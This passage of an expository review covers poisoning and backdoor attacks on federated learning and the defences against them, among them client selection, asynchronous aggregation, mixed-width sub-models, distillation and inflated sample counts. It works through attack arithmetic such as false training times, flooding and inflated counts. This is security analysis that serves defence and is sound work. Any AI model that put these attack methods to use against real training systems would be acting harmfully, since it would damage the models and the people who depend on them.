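The server can also try to avoid stragglers when it selects devices. In one method, FedCS, each device estimates how long its training will take, and the server selects only devices whose estimates are below a threshold. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) reports that this can halve the time needed to reach a target accuracy. But an attacker can report a short time to get selected, then meet it by sending a crafted update without training.

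In the earlier example of one malicious phone among 1.5 million, random selection included it once in 5,000 rounds. If false reports got it selected every round, its average influence would be 5,000 times as high.

Another method, TiFL, groups devices into tiers of similar speed and selects the devices for each round from one tier. This lets slow devices take part, but attackers can choose their tier by adjusting how quickly they respond. If 10 of 100 devices are attackers and the server divides the devices into five tiers of 20, the attackers make up half of a tier when they all get into the same one. The median then no longer has an honest majority in rounds that use that tier.

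Other rules favour devices on which the current model has a high error, because the model can learn the most from their data. Németh and colleagues report that one such rule, pow-d, needed half as many rounds as random selection to reach 60% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An attacker can report a falsely high error but may not need to, because a model that is learning correctly has a high error on flipped labels. These rules therefore favour a device with flipped labels even if it reports its true error. A related method, q-FFL, gives devices with high error more weight during training, which would further increase such a device's influence.

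Németh and colleagues warn more generally that attackers may change their behaviour or their data so that the server favours them. In their example, a rule favours devices with small updates, and an attacker could satisfy it by training a backdoor at a very low learning rate.

A server can instead select devices by their past behaviour. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is wasteful to keep selecting devices whose updates the server has already rejected. In a small experiment, 15 of 50 devices were malicious and the server used ten per round. Selecting only honest devices gave a final accuracy about 5% higher than selecting at random and discarding the malicious updates. The paper's defence, MAB-RFL, counts how many of each device's updates its filters have accepted and rejected. It then draws the device's chance of selection from a beta distribution,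 which covers values between 0 and 1. With B accepted and M rejected updates, the average chance is (B + 1)/(B + M + 2).

An attacker can exploit this rule by behaving well at first. A device with 30 accepted updates followed by 10 rejected ones still has an average chance of 74%. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a successor, FPD, that also keeps a record of the last ten times the server selected each device. FPD uses whichever record is worse. For the same device, the recent record contains only rejections, so the average chance falls to 8%.

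FPD combines this selection rule with two filters and a step that corrects suspicious updates. The main comparison used CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 50 devices, and an attack that adds noise too small for many filters to detect. Accuracy without an attack was 75.5%. With FPD, it was 74.8% when 10% of devices were malicious, 73.4% at 30% and 71.6% at 48%. With the median, accuracy was 67.8% at 10% but fell to chance level at 40%.

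The selection rule contributed little to these results. With 30% of devices malicious, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points, depending on the attack. The experiments also did not include an attacker who earns trust before turning malicious, which the recent record is meant to detect.

An attacker could also adapt to the ten-selection window. A device with nine accepted updates and one rejected would keep an average chance of 83%, and a backdoor can last for many rounds between poisoned updates. Any update that gets past the filters improves the device's record. The server can keep a record only if it recognizes returning devices, which it cannot do if phones take part anonymously, as in Google's system. If an operator admits fake devices, an attacker with a bad record can return under a new identity.

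### Using updates as they arrive

In asynchronous training, the server applies each update when it arrives and sends the new model to the device that sent the update. Fast devices never wait for slow ones, but slow devices often send updates based on an old model. The staleness of an update, τ, is the number of times the server has changed the model since the device downloaded it. If a device downloads version 100 and its update arrives when the server has reached version 110, then τ = 10.

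Many servers give stale updates less weight:

G(t+1) = G(t) + η s(τ) w_i u_i

Here u_i is the update the device computed from the older model G(t − τ), w_i is the device's usual weight, and s(τ) is a factor that shrinks as the staleness τ grows. With s(τ) = 1/(1 + τ), a fresh update gets its full weight and one with τ = 10 gets an eleventh of it.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum do not apply directly because they compare several updates computed from the same model, and here the server has one update at a time. If it compares the latest updates from several devices, honest ones may differ simply because they started from different versions of the model. *AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) identifies this staleness as the main difficulty in defending asynchronous training, because it makes honest updates noisy and so harder to tell from poisoned ones.

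Asynchronous training also removes the limit of one update per device per round. Suppose 5 of 100 devices are malicious and send updates ten times as often as the rest. They would send 50 updates for every 95 honest ones, or about 34% of the total. If they sent updates more than 19 times as often, they would send the majority, and a median over the most recent updates would no longer be safe.

Reducing the weight of stale updates makes this worse. In the example, 145 updates arrive in the time an honest device takes to produce one, so an honest update has a staleness of about 144. A malicious device takes about a tenth of that time, so its update has a staleness of about 13.5. With s(τ) = 1/(1 + τ), each malicious update has ten times the weight of an honest one, and the five malicious devices have about 84% of the total weight. A gentler discount would give them less, but any discount favours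 devices that respond quickly.

*Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) argues that the difficulty of defending asynchronous training depends on the number of malicious updates rather than malicious devices, and that robust rules should weight their inputs accordingly. But a guarantee that assumes a limited number of malicious updates does not help if attackers can send as many as they like. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier theory, which either limited the malicious share of updates or assumed that most delays stay below a known maximum.

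Their own method, Throttle, reduces the weight of repeated updates. A device's first update has weight 1/n, where n is the number of devices, its second 1/q, its third 1/q² and so on, with q greater than 1. Once every device has reported, the server resets the weights and sends all devices the current model. Between resets, one device can contribute a total weight of at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1), however often it reports. At q = 2, this limit is still slightly more than the combined weight of all devices' first updates. A larger q limits flooding more strictly but wastes more of the work done by fast, honest devices.

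Otsuka and colleagues tested Throttle on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 5 malicious devices out of 25. The malicious devices sent between a third and 94% of all updates. Throttle stayed accurate under flooding that made several earlier defences much less accurate. Against a standard attack called Empire, however, it reached only about 60% accuracy, while two other methods reached 94% and 96%. Both the experiments and the theory assume that all devices draw on the same data.

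Waiting for every device before each reset creates another weakness. A malicious device that never reports prevents the reset, so the other devices' weights keep shrinking until the model barely changes. The experiments included one very slow honest device, which had little effect, but it eventually reported.

### Defences for asynchronous training

AFLGuard avoids comparing devices with one another. The server keeps a small set of clean data and uses it to compute an update of its own, u_s. It accepts a device's update only if

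‖u_i − u_s‖ ≤ λ‖u_s‖

where λ sets the tolerance. This limits both length and direction, though not very tightly. Fang and colleagues used λ = 1.5 or 1.8. At 1.5, the server would accept an update pointing in exactly the opposite direction to its own, as long as it was no more than half as long.

AFLGuard was tested with 100 clean samples at the server and 20% of devices malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 40 devices, AFLGuard and undefended asynchronous training both reached 74% accuracy when there was no attack. An attack designed against AFLGuard reduced its accuracy to 64% and that of undefended training to 10%. Under a backdoor attack, AFLGuard had 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate, compared with 24% and 99% without a defence. On MNIST, a model trained only on the clean samples reached 79% accuracy, while AFLGuard reached at least 93% under every attack tested.

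The server needs more than the 100 clean samples, because Fang and colleagues chose λ using another 200 that matched the devices' overall data. They proved that AFLGuard limits the damage from any number of malicious devices, but the proof assumes that all devices have data from the same distribution and that the model is simpler than a neural network.

Catalyst, the defence proposed by Cox and colleagues, needs no clean data, but the server does need an upper limit f on the number of malicious devices. The server waits for 2f + 1 updates computed from the latest model, groups them by direction and keeps the largest group. It then shortens unusually long updates and averages the group. It compares each late update with the earlier updates to the same version of the model and adds those that pass, giving older ones less weight. Because it waits for a batch, Catalyst is only partly asynchronous.

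Catalyst accepts only one update per device for each version of the model, so attackers gain nothing by reporting more often, but they can still gain by reporting first. If f = 10, the server waits for 21 updates, and ten fast attackers can supply nearly half of them. The 11 honest updates must then be similar enough to form the largest group. If the operator wrongly sets f = 5, the server waits for only 11 updates, and the same attackers can supply ten of them.

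Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst with 10 malicious devices out of 40. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 7,000 seconds of simulated training. BASGD is an earlier defence that collects updates in several buffers and takes the median of the buffers' averages.

| Method | No attack | Random updates | Reversed and enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| BASGD | 42.8% | 55.5% | 39.3% |
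| Catalyst | 64.6% | 62.2% | 68.7% |

Catalyst's accuracy was higher under one of the attacks than with no attack, probably because the settings differed. The server waited for two updates before changing the model when there were no attackers, but for 21 when there were ten. In a separate backdoor test on MNIST, Catalyst lowered the attack success rate from 99.1% to 0.5% while keeping about 97% accuracy.

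The devices in these experiments did not differ greatly in speed. Their training times averaged 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, so most took between 60 and 140 seconds. The attackers also kept sending updates. If f attackers stay silent, the server can collect the 2f + 1 updates it needs only if there are at least 3f + 1 devices, so a group of 40 can include at most 13 attackers. In another test, Catalyst remained accurate with close to 45% of 60 devices malicious. With 27 attackers, it would need 55 updates, more than the 33 honest devices could supply alone.

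SecureAFL, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, introduced in April 2026, needs neither clean data nor a known number of attackers. It compares each device with its own past. When an update arrives, the server calculates how much it differs from the device's previous update, relative to how much the model has changed between the two versions the device used:

‖u_i,new − u_i,old‖ / ‖G_new − G_old‖

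The server rejects the update if this ratio is above the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. It then uses every other device's last update, corrected for how the model has changed, to estimate what that device would send if it trained on the current model. Finally, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of these estimates and the new update, if accepted. Each device has at most one value in the median, so an attacker cannot add more values by sending more updates, but honest devices must still be in the majority.

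Gao and colleagues compared SecureAFL with AFLGuard and other defences on 50 devices, 20% of them malicious. One of the attacks, Min-Max, sends damaging updates that stay close to the honest ones. The backdoor attack in the table scales up its updates.

| Data and attack | Undefended | AFLGuard | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 16% | 61% | 68% |
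| CIFAR-10, backdoor: accuracy / attack success | 15% / 100% | 56% / 26% | 71% / 3% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, Min-Max | 5% | 8% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100, backdoor: accuracy / attack success | 5% / 100% | 35% / 18% | 47% / 3% |

AFLGuard failed on CIFAR-100 under Min-Max, perhaps partly because it had only 100 clean samples, about one for each of the 100 classes. It also failed on Fashion-MNIST, even under simple attacks, when Gao and colleagues increased label skew, because honest updates no longer resembled the server's own. SecureAFL remained stable at the same levels of skew, and when the maximum delay rose from 5 to 50 model versions. Minghong Fang worked on both defences, so the comparison does not come from a rival group.

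All parts of SecureAFL contributed to its results. On Fashion-MNIST, the full defence limited the same backdoor to a 7% success rate. Replacing the median with an average raised this to 36%, removing the filter raised it to 41%, and removing the estimates raised it to 90%. The estimates helped even though they were inaccurate. Late in training, their average error was still 59% of the length of the true update.

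Those estimates make SecureAFL hard to use with a large population of devices. The server must store a history for every device and produce a new estimate for each one whenever an update arrives. Gao and colleagues found the overhead modest with up to 300 devices. With 1.5 million devices and a model the size of Gboard's, three stored differences per device would take up about 25 terabytes, and each arriving update would require 1.5 million estimates. The histories also let the server infer more about individual devices, a privacy risk that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

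Gao and colleagues did not test attackers who report more often than other devices. They simulated delays by picking a device at random each time, so 20% of the devices sent about 20% of the updates. Sending more updates gives an attacker no extra votes in the median, but it could weaken the filter, because the server adds every update's ratio to its list, even when it rejects the update. If attackers send 34% of the updates and have the highest ratios, the 80th percentile falls among their values, and many of their updates pass.

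A defence that compares each device with its own past updates could also mistake changes in working conditions for attacks. In the earlier two-parameter example, a phone that completes 50 steps one day and only five the next changes its update by 0.68, more than the length of the five-step update. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that differences in data and devices undermine both similarity between models and consistency over time as signs of honesty. The experiments with AFLGuard and SecureAFL could not show the effect of uneven local work because each device computed a single gradient per update.

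## Devices that train models of different sizes

Some devices lack the memory to train the shared model. An operator can exclude them, as Google did with phones that had less than 2 GB of memory, but the model then learns nothing from their data. The operator can instead give each weak device a sub-model, a smaller network cut from the shared one, and merge its update into the matching part of the full network. The server then averages some parts of the model over many devices and others over only a few, and an attacker has more influence over the parts that few devices train.

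### Cutting and recombining the model

Each layer of an image classifier has channels that respond to different features of the picture, and most parameters connect a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. *HeteroFL* (Diao, Tarokh and Ding, 2020) gave weak devices only the first channels of each layer. A half-width device trains the first half of the channels, and a quarter-width device trains the first quarter. Halving the channels in every layer leaves about a quarter of the parameters, so a half-width device trains about a quarter of the model and a quarter-width device about a sixteenth. The server chooses each device's width based on the computing power and connection that the device reports.

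Letting some devices train a larger network can make the shared model much more accurate. In experiments by Diao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the shared model reached 77.1% accuracy when every device trained a network with a sixteenth of the channels, 90.3% when about half the devices trained the full network instead, and 92.0% when all of them did.

In HeteroFL, the data on weak devices never influence the outer channels directly. *FedRolex* (Alam, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore shifts the selection of channels a device trains by one each round. If a layer has five channels and a device can train three, it gets channels 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, then 3 to 5, then 4, 5 and 1. Weak devices eventually train every channel, and the shared model can be larger than any single device could train.

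Both methods average each parameter separately, over the devices whose sub-models contain it:

G_j(t+1) = G_j(t) + (1/n_j) Σ u_ij

Here n_j is the number of devices that trained parameter j in the round, u_ij is device i's update to that parameter, and the sum runs over those n_j devices. If no device trained the parameter, it does not change. Neither method weights devices by their number of samples.

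### More influence in the outer channels

The attacker's share of each parameter follows from this rule by arithmetic. Suppose HeteroFL trains a model on three full-width, three half-width and four quarter-width devices, and one of the full-width devices is malicious:

| Part of a hidden layer | Share of its parameters | Devices that train it | Attacker's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1/16 | 10 | 1/10 |
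| Middle band | 3/16 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Outer parameters | 3/4 | 3 | 1/3 |

Averaged over all the parameters in the layer, the attacker's share is about 29%, nearly three times what it would be if all ten devices trained the full model. To replace the outer parameters in one round, the attacker needs to multiply the desired change by three instead of ten. A malicious quarter-width device contributes a tenth of the average in the core and has no direct influence on the layer's other parameters. But every sub-model includes the core, so damage there affects devices of every width.

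Robust aggregation rules also have fewer values to work with in the outer parameters, which only the three full-width devices train. The median fails there once two of those devices are malicious, although two devices are only a fifth of the total. A trimmed mean that removes 30% of the values at each end removes nothing from a set of three if the server rounds down. Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker, more than the three available here. If all three full-width devices were malicious, they would supply every update to three quarters of the layer. The server could fall back on the half-width model, but the attackers would still supply half of the updates to its middle band.

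Attackers can overstate their device's power, just as they can report a false training time. If all attackers claim they can train the full-width model, the formula for missed deadlines gives their share of the devices that train the outer parameters, with r now the fraction of honest devices that can train the full model. If 0.1% of devices are malicious and r = 1%, that share is 9%. In a round of 100 devices that includes one attacker, there is a 37% chance that no honest device trains the outer parameters, in which case the attacker alone determines their new values with an update of ordinary size.

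FedRolex does not change the shares within a round, because all windows in its formula start at the same channel and there is still a part that only full-width devices train. But that part moves between rounds, so weak devices later retrain channels that an attacker has changed. In HeteroFL, only full-width devices ever change the outer parameters. A backdoor there might last longer because few honest updates overwrite it, which is also why backdoors with rare trigger words lasted longer in the Reddit experiment.

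One experiment supports part of this argument in a related setting. In *Backdoor Attack to Giant Model in Fragment-Sharing Federated Learning*, Qi, Ma and colleagues studied ten devices that exchanged parts of a network directly, without a server. Each device shared only certain layers, and only the two malicious devices shared the network's third and fourth blocks of layers. Each honest device averaged the two malicious copies of these blocks with its own, so the attackers' copies made up two thirds of the average. With three of the four triggers, the attack success rate came close to 100% within about 20 rounds, while accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images stayed above 90%. The attack was no more effective when it targeted every layer.

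When the attackers changed only the last layer, which two honest devices also shared, all four triggers failed. This result fits the coverage argument but does not prove it, because the last layer may be too small to hold the backdoor. The devices differed in which layers they shared, not in width, so the exact shares in the table remain untested.

Qi and colleagues also split the backdoor between the attackers, with one sharing the third block and the other sharing the fourth block and the last layer. Together, the two parts again gave most triggers a success rate close to 100%, but either part alone usually achieved less than 20%. A check on individual devices could therefore miss this attack. Qi and colleagues also point out that the trimmed mean may not work at all when the parts that devices share barely overlap.

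### A language model that writes the averaging rule

Most robust aggregation rules assume that updates cover the same parameters. *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) tested whether a large language model could choose a suitable rule by inspecting the updates. Every ten rounds, the server calls Claude Opus 5.5, which runs code on the server to analyse the devices' models and reads only the printed results. It can test up to six candidate models per call on 500 labelled images. It then submits a short program that combines the updates until the next call. The server checks the program's output every round and uses plain averaging if the output is invalid. A run of 60 rounds cost $0.79 on average.

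In the attack experiments, ten devices trained on CIFAR-10 with moderate label skew, and three of them were malicious. They either reversed their updates and tripled them, or trained on flipped labels. The comparison included FLTrust, which scores each update against one that the server trains on its own clean data. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over two runs under attack:

| Method | No attack | Reversed updates | Flipped labels |
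|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| FedReason | 87.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

From the first round on, FedReason excluded all three devices that sent reversed updates and no honest ones. In one of these runs, the server's standard summary had marked all seven honest devices as suspicious, because the three long malicious updates dominated the averages used for comparison. The language model instead compared devices in pairs, which showed that the three malicious updates pointed in similar directions, away from the rest. FedReason took longer to detect the devices that trained on flipped labels, excluding them permanently from round 11 in one run and round 21 in the other.

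These results are good, but FLTrust did slightly better in all four attack runs. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, and every device trained the full model. If the three attackers had been the only full-width devices in a mixed group, no way of combining the updates could have recovered honest values for the outer parameters.

FedReason also depends heavily on the 500 labelled images. In a single-run comparison without attackers, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 38.8% when the language model could not use the images, because it kept a harmful rule for the whole run. With the images and no attackers, FedReason beat plain averaging by an average of 1.3 percentage points across 12 runs with label skew.

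### Honest devices that look malicious

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested mixed widths only in runs without attackers. They used the same three full-width, three half-width and four quarter-width devices as in the example above. On CIFAR-100, FedReason was more accurate than HeteroFL at every width. On CIFAR-10, FedReason identified two honest half-width devices as poisoners in one of the two runs.

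Neither device had any pictures of one class, and ordinary training lowers the model's output for a class that is missing from a device's data. Both devices therefore sent updates that strongly lowered the output for that class, and the language model classified this as label flipping. From round 21 on, FedReason excluded the two devices in 36 of 40 rounds.

In FedReason's worse run, the half-width model was 58.5% accurate at round 20 and 63.4% at round 40, when the server included both devices. At rounds 30, 50 and 60, when the server excluded them, accuracy was between 52.5% and 53.8%. FedReason's other run ended at 79.1%. HeteroFL's reported average and spread imply that its half-width model reached about 71% in one run and 80% in the other, so FedReason's worse run ended at least 17 points lower than either of HeteroFL's. Two runs are too few to show how much of that gap the exclusion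 caused, but the changes within the worse run suggest that it did real harm.

Testing on the labelled images did not reveal the mistake, because the server tested only the full-width model. Excluding the two devices even improved that model's accuracy on the class in question. The mistake would also have helped a real attacker, because removing two of the six devices from the middle band would have raised a malicious full-width device's share there from 1/6 to 1/4.

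Differences in width can cause false alarms even when devices have similar data. Many defences compare the directions of two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and negative for opposing ones. If honest devices make exactly the same change to every parameter they share, and the server fills in the missing parameters with zeros, the cosine equals the ratio of the widths. It is 0.5 between a full-width and a half-width device and 0.25 between a full-width and a quarter-width device, so the narrow devices wrongly appear to disagree with the full-width one.

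Comparing only the parameters that a device trained removes this effect but can put wide devices at a disadvantage. Most of a full-width device's parameters are trained by only two other devices, and an average of two updates is noisier than an average of nine. If each update is a common change plus random noise three times as large, the expected cosine with the average of the others is about 0.22 for a quarter-width device and about 0.14 for a full-width device.

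This may explain another error in the FedReason experiments. In a CIFAR-100 run, a rule based on such comparisons reduced the weights of the three full-width devices to about 0.02 each, compared with 0.1 under equal weighting. At round 11 the language model identified this as "an artifact of heterogeneous widths" and replaced the rule. A fixed rule would have kept giving low weights to the only devices that trained the outer parameters.

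The length of an update also depends on the model's width. If all parameters change by similar amounts, a quarter-width update is a quarter as long as a full-width one. As with unfinished training, a norm bound that suits the longest honest updates is too loose for the shortest. A quarter-width attacker could stay within the bound while sending an update four times as long as an honest one of the same width, all of it in the core.

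### Making updates comparable

In *FedHAN*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues, the server stores each device's past updates and uses them, instead of zeros, to fill in the parameters missing from the device's sub-model update. The server then measures how far each completed update is from the overall update, groups the devices by this distance and removes the furthest group.

With 10 of 50 devices malicious, FedHAN classified 87% of devices correctly under a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 and 82% under label flipping. Two earlier detectors scored 63% to 75%. But a detector that never flagged a device would classify about 80% correctly, so the result for label flipping is weak. Model widths also varied little, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The experiment also included label skew and late updates, so it is impossible to tell how much the method helped with differences in width.

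Filling in parameters does not help when devices use entirely different kinds of network, because their parameters do not correspond. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets each device keep its own network and adds small trainable components, called adapters, to the first and last layers. Devices share only the adapters. An adapter changes a layer's weights by the product BA of two thin matrices. The singular values of A measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The server calculates how concentrated these values are for each device and removes devices whose concentration differs too much from the average.

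Zhang and colleagues chose A because it remained more stable than B across devices and rounds. In their example run, the five largest singular values made up a smaller share of the total on two malicious devices than on an honest one, and they report the same pattern in other settings. However, a score based on distance from the average can also penalize an honest device with unusual data.

### Exchanging predictions instead of parameters

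Devices with different networks can also share their models' predictions. The server chooses a set of public, unlabelled samples, and each device returns a list of class probabilities for every sample. The server averages the lists for each sample and trains its own model to reproduce the averages, a technique called knowledge distillation. The networks can differ completely as long as they predict the same classes.

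An attacker has less room in this format, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and must add up to 1. If a fraction α of the devices is malicious, the average prediction is

Y = (1 − α)Y_H + αY_B

where Y_H is the honest devices' average and Y_B the attackers'. To change the most likely class, attackers put all their probability on a rival class. They succeed if the honest devices favour the correct class over that rival by less than α/(1 − α). With 10% of devices malicious, this margin is 11 percentage points, so only uncertain predictions change. With 45%, it is 82 points. Plain averaging of parameters has no such limit.

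*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) tested this with 9 malicious devices out of 20. Without an attack, accuracy on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 80.2%. When the attackers agreed on a random label for each sample, accuracy fell only to 76.9%. It fell to 54.6% when they chose the class least likely according to the honest devices' predictions, and to 45.9% when they chose the class least similar to the correct one. The last result is an upper estimate of the damage, since the attackers used a separately trained model to measure similarity. In both targeted attacks, the attackers also saw the honest devices' predictions before sending their own.

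The paper's defence, ExpGuard, reduces a device's weight each round according to how unusual its predictions are across the whole public set. It restored accuracy under the strongest of these attacks to 79.2%. Attackers could get around it by copying, for each sample, the honest device's prediction that did the most damage. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy without an attack was 66.8%, ExpGuard kept accuracy at 57.2% or higher under undisguised attacks, but accuracy fell to 46.4% under the worst disguised attack. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against disguised attacks.

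All devices in these experiments used the same network and had data from the same distribution, so the experiments test the exchange of predictions but not differences between devices. Such differences would probably make disguised attacks easier, because honest predictions would vary more and give the attackers more to choose from. Roux and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, but *Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* shows that manipulated predictions can also plant a backdoor in the shared model.

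Alam and colleagues say distillation methods are vulnerable to backdoors because these methods are incompatible with secure aggregation. That reasoning is doubtful, because secure aggregation would hide the individual predictions that a defence such as ExpGuard needs to inspect. Sub-model training can run under secure aggregation, but the server then cannot check which device changed the outer parameters.

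## Unequal amounts of data and self-reported sample counts

Federated averaging weights each device's update by the number of samples the device reports, so an attacker can give its update more weight by overstating that number, without changing the update.

Weighting by count makes statistical sense. If all devices draw independent samples from the same distribution, the variance of the random error in an update is proportional to 1/s_i, so larger datasets give more reliable updates. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best estimate of the true update is then the count-weighted average. This does not hold if devices have samples in common.

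The server usually cannot check the counts, because the data stay on the devices. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that it has neither the authority nor an effective means to do so. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) still relies on the counts. It treats dataset size as the only fact about a device's data that the server may know, and scores each device's dataset size from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. If honest devices hold 50 to 200 samples and an attacker claims 10,000, the attacker scores 1 and no honest device scores above 0.02.

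### The effect of a false count

Suppose ten devices hold 100 samples each, so each has a weight of 10%. If one reports 10,000 samples, its weight rises to 10,000/10,900, or about 92%.

Under plain averaging, a false count has much the same effect as scaling up the update. With η = 1, the device needs to send only 1.09d, instead of 10d, to move the model by d. Model replacement then works with an update of ordinary length, which norm bounding does not shorten. A weighted median also fails, because it takes the value at the midpoint of the total weight, so a device with more than half the weight determines every parameter.

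The server could ignore the counts, but the device might really hold 10,000 samples. Capping the counts is a compromise. The table shows the drawbacks of each choice in this example. The last column gives the number of equally weighted samples that would produce an equally reliable average, assuming that the claim is true and that all samples come from the same distribution.

| Treatment of counts | Weight of the device claiming 10,000 | Effective number of samples if the claim is true |
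|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 10% | 1,110 |
| Cap at 200 | 18% | 1,340 |
| Cap at 900 | 50% | 3,300 |
| Trust them | 92% | 10,900 |

Ignoring the self-reported sample counts wastes about nine tenths of the data if the device is honest, but trusting them gives an attacker control. Capping the counts at 200 is nearly as safe as ignoring them but recovers little of that data.

### Experiments with false counts

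An attacker with little data can claim to have a normal amount, and one with a normal amount can claim to have far more. Shi and colleagues tested only the first lie, arguing that a server would notice an unusually large claim. In their experiment, all twenty devices trained on CIFAR-10 in every round. Honest devices held 2,500 images each and attackers held 100 each, but every device had equal weight. With ten attackers, weighting by true counts would have given the attackers a combined 3.8% of the weight instead of 50%.

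With ten attackers, accuracy fell to about 20% under Multi-Krum but stayed within about ten points of its no-attack level under the median. With eight attackers, false sample counts lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by about 20%, while flipped labels or reversed updates lowered it by 2% to 5%.

These results reveal little about the danger of trusting self-reported counts. The median and Multi-Krum ignore counts in their basic form, so the attackers would have had the same influence without lying. The experiment mainly shows the harm of weighting devices equally when many have little data. Multi-Krum may also have favoured the attackers because 100 images allow only a twenty-fifth as many training steps per pass, which would make the attackers' updates small and similar.

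*Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested inflated sample counts. It divided each of three data sets among about 3,000 devices so that most had very few samples and a few had thousands. On CIFAR-10, devices held 16 images on average and 8,933 at most. The server drew 50 devices per round, and 10% of all devices were malicious.

Without an attack, rules that used the counts were more accurate than rules that ignored them on all three data sets. Yi and colleagues then had the attackers report the average count of their own devices plus a multiple of the standard deviation. At the highest multiple, ten, the reported count on CIFAR-10 is roughly 2,000 images, still well below the size of the largest honest dataset. A server would therefore have trouble detecting the false count, contrary to what Shi and colleagues assumed.

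The table shows accuracy with five attackers in each round and similar data on all devices. On MNIST, the attackers shifted the average honest update by too little to stand out from the normal variation. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, weighted here by sample count.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, flipped labels: average count | CIFAR-10, flipped labels: inflated count | MNIST, small shift: average count | MNIST, small shift: inflated count |
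|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule that ignores counts | 51.4% | 51.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Weighted average | 57.0% | 15.0% | 92.5% | 16.1% |
| Norm bounding | 60.2% | 17.5% | 98.3% | 12.8% |
| Geometric median | 62.2% | 29.3% | 99.1% | 19.2% |

Using the counts raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 11 points when attackers reported the average count, but lowered it by 22 points or more when they inflated their counts. The first row somewhat overstates accuracy because it takes the best of several rules for each attack. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, Krum was the best rule, while the unweighted median reached only 27.9%.

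A backdoor may depend less on the exact weights. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested an attack with six malicious devices in each attack round and multiplied every device's count-based weight by a random factor. Even when the factor's standard deviation was half its mean, the attack success rate stayed at 100% on MNIST and about 94% on CIFAR-10. However, the factors did not systematically favour or penalize the attackers, so the test does not show what would happen if the server gave the attackers much less weight.

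### Capping the counts

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) proposed a way to choose the cap. The operator decides what share of devices might be malicious, α, and what share of the total weight the aggregation rule can tolerate from them, α*. The server replaces every count above a cap U with U. It picks the largest U at which the fraction α of devices with the largest counts holds no more than α* of the total weight.

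This works without knowing which devices are malicious, because no group of that size can have more weight than the devices with the largest counts. In the ten-device example, with α = 10% and α* = 50%, the condition is U/(U + 900) ≤ 0.5, so U can be at most 900. A cap of 200 corresponds to a stricter α* of about 18%. If the operator allows for two attackers and both claim 10,000, the cap at α* = 50% falls to 400.

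Portnoy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, where each speaking role was a device. Either one attacker claimed 10 million samples or 10% of devices claimed 1 million each. When the server trusted these counts, even the weighted median and trimmed mean failed, but both remained stable with capped counts. Without an attack, capping was about as accurate as using the full counts and more accurate than ignoring them, especially with the median.

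The claims in these experiments were extreme, since 10 million samples is more than 160 times the whole MNIST training set. A cap at α* = 50% still leaves attackers with up to half the weight, which is too much for plain averaging. The journal version (2022) reports that on MNIST, plain averaging did better in most attacks when the server ignored the counts than when it capped them. The limit applies to the whole population, so attackers can exceed it by chance in a round with few devices.

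Yi and colleagues found that capping reported sample counts and using a trimmed mean gave stable but not very accurate results. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, accuracy was 47.5% when attackers reported average counts and 45.6% when they inflated them. Under the small-shift attack, accuracy was below 15%, but the trimmed mean did almost as badly without any counts, so the cap was probably not the main cause.

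Even with a cap on reported counts, the server cannot tell whether a device has as many samples as it claims. In the ten-device example, an attacker with a single sample can still claim 200. The server also cannot apply such a cap under secure aggregation if it sees only the sum of the counts.

The training software on the device can also limit how many samples it uses. This addresses a different attack, in which someone fills an untampered phone with thousands of poisoned photographs, so the reported sample count is true. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such limits effective against data poisoning. The limits do not stop an attacker who has replaced the software, and they discard useful data on honest devices. Portnoy and colleagues observe that training usually works better if honest devices use all their samples and the server caps only the weight it gives each device.

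### Judging the count and the update together

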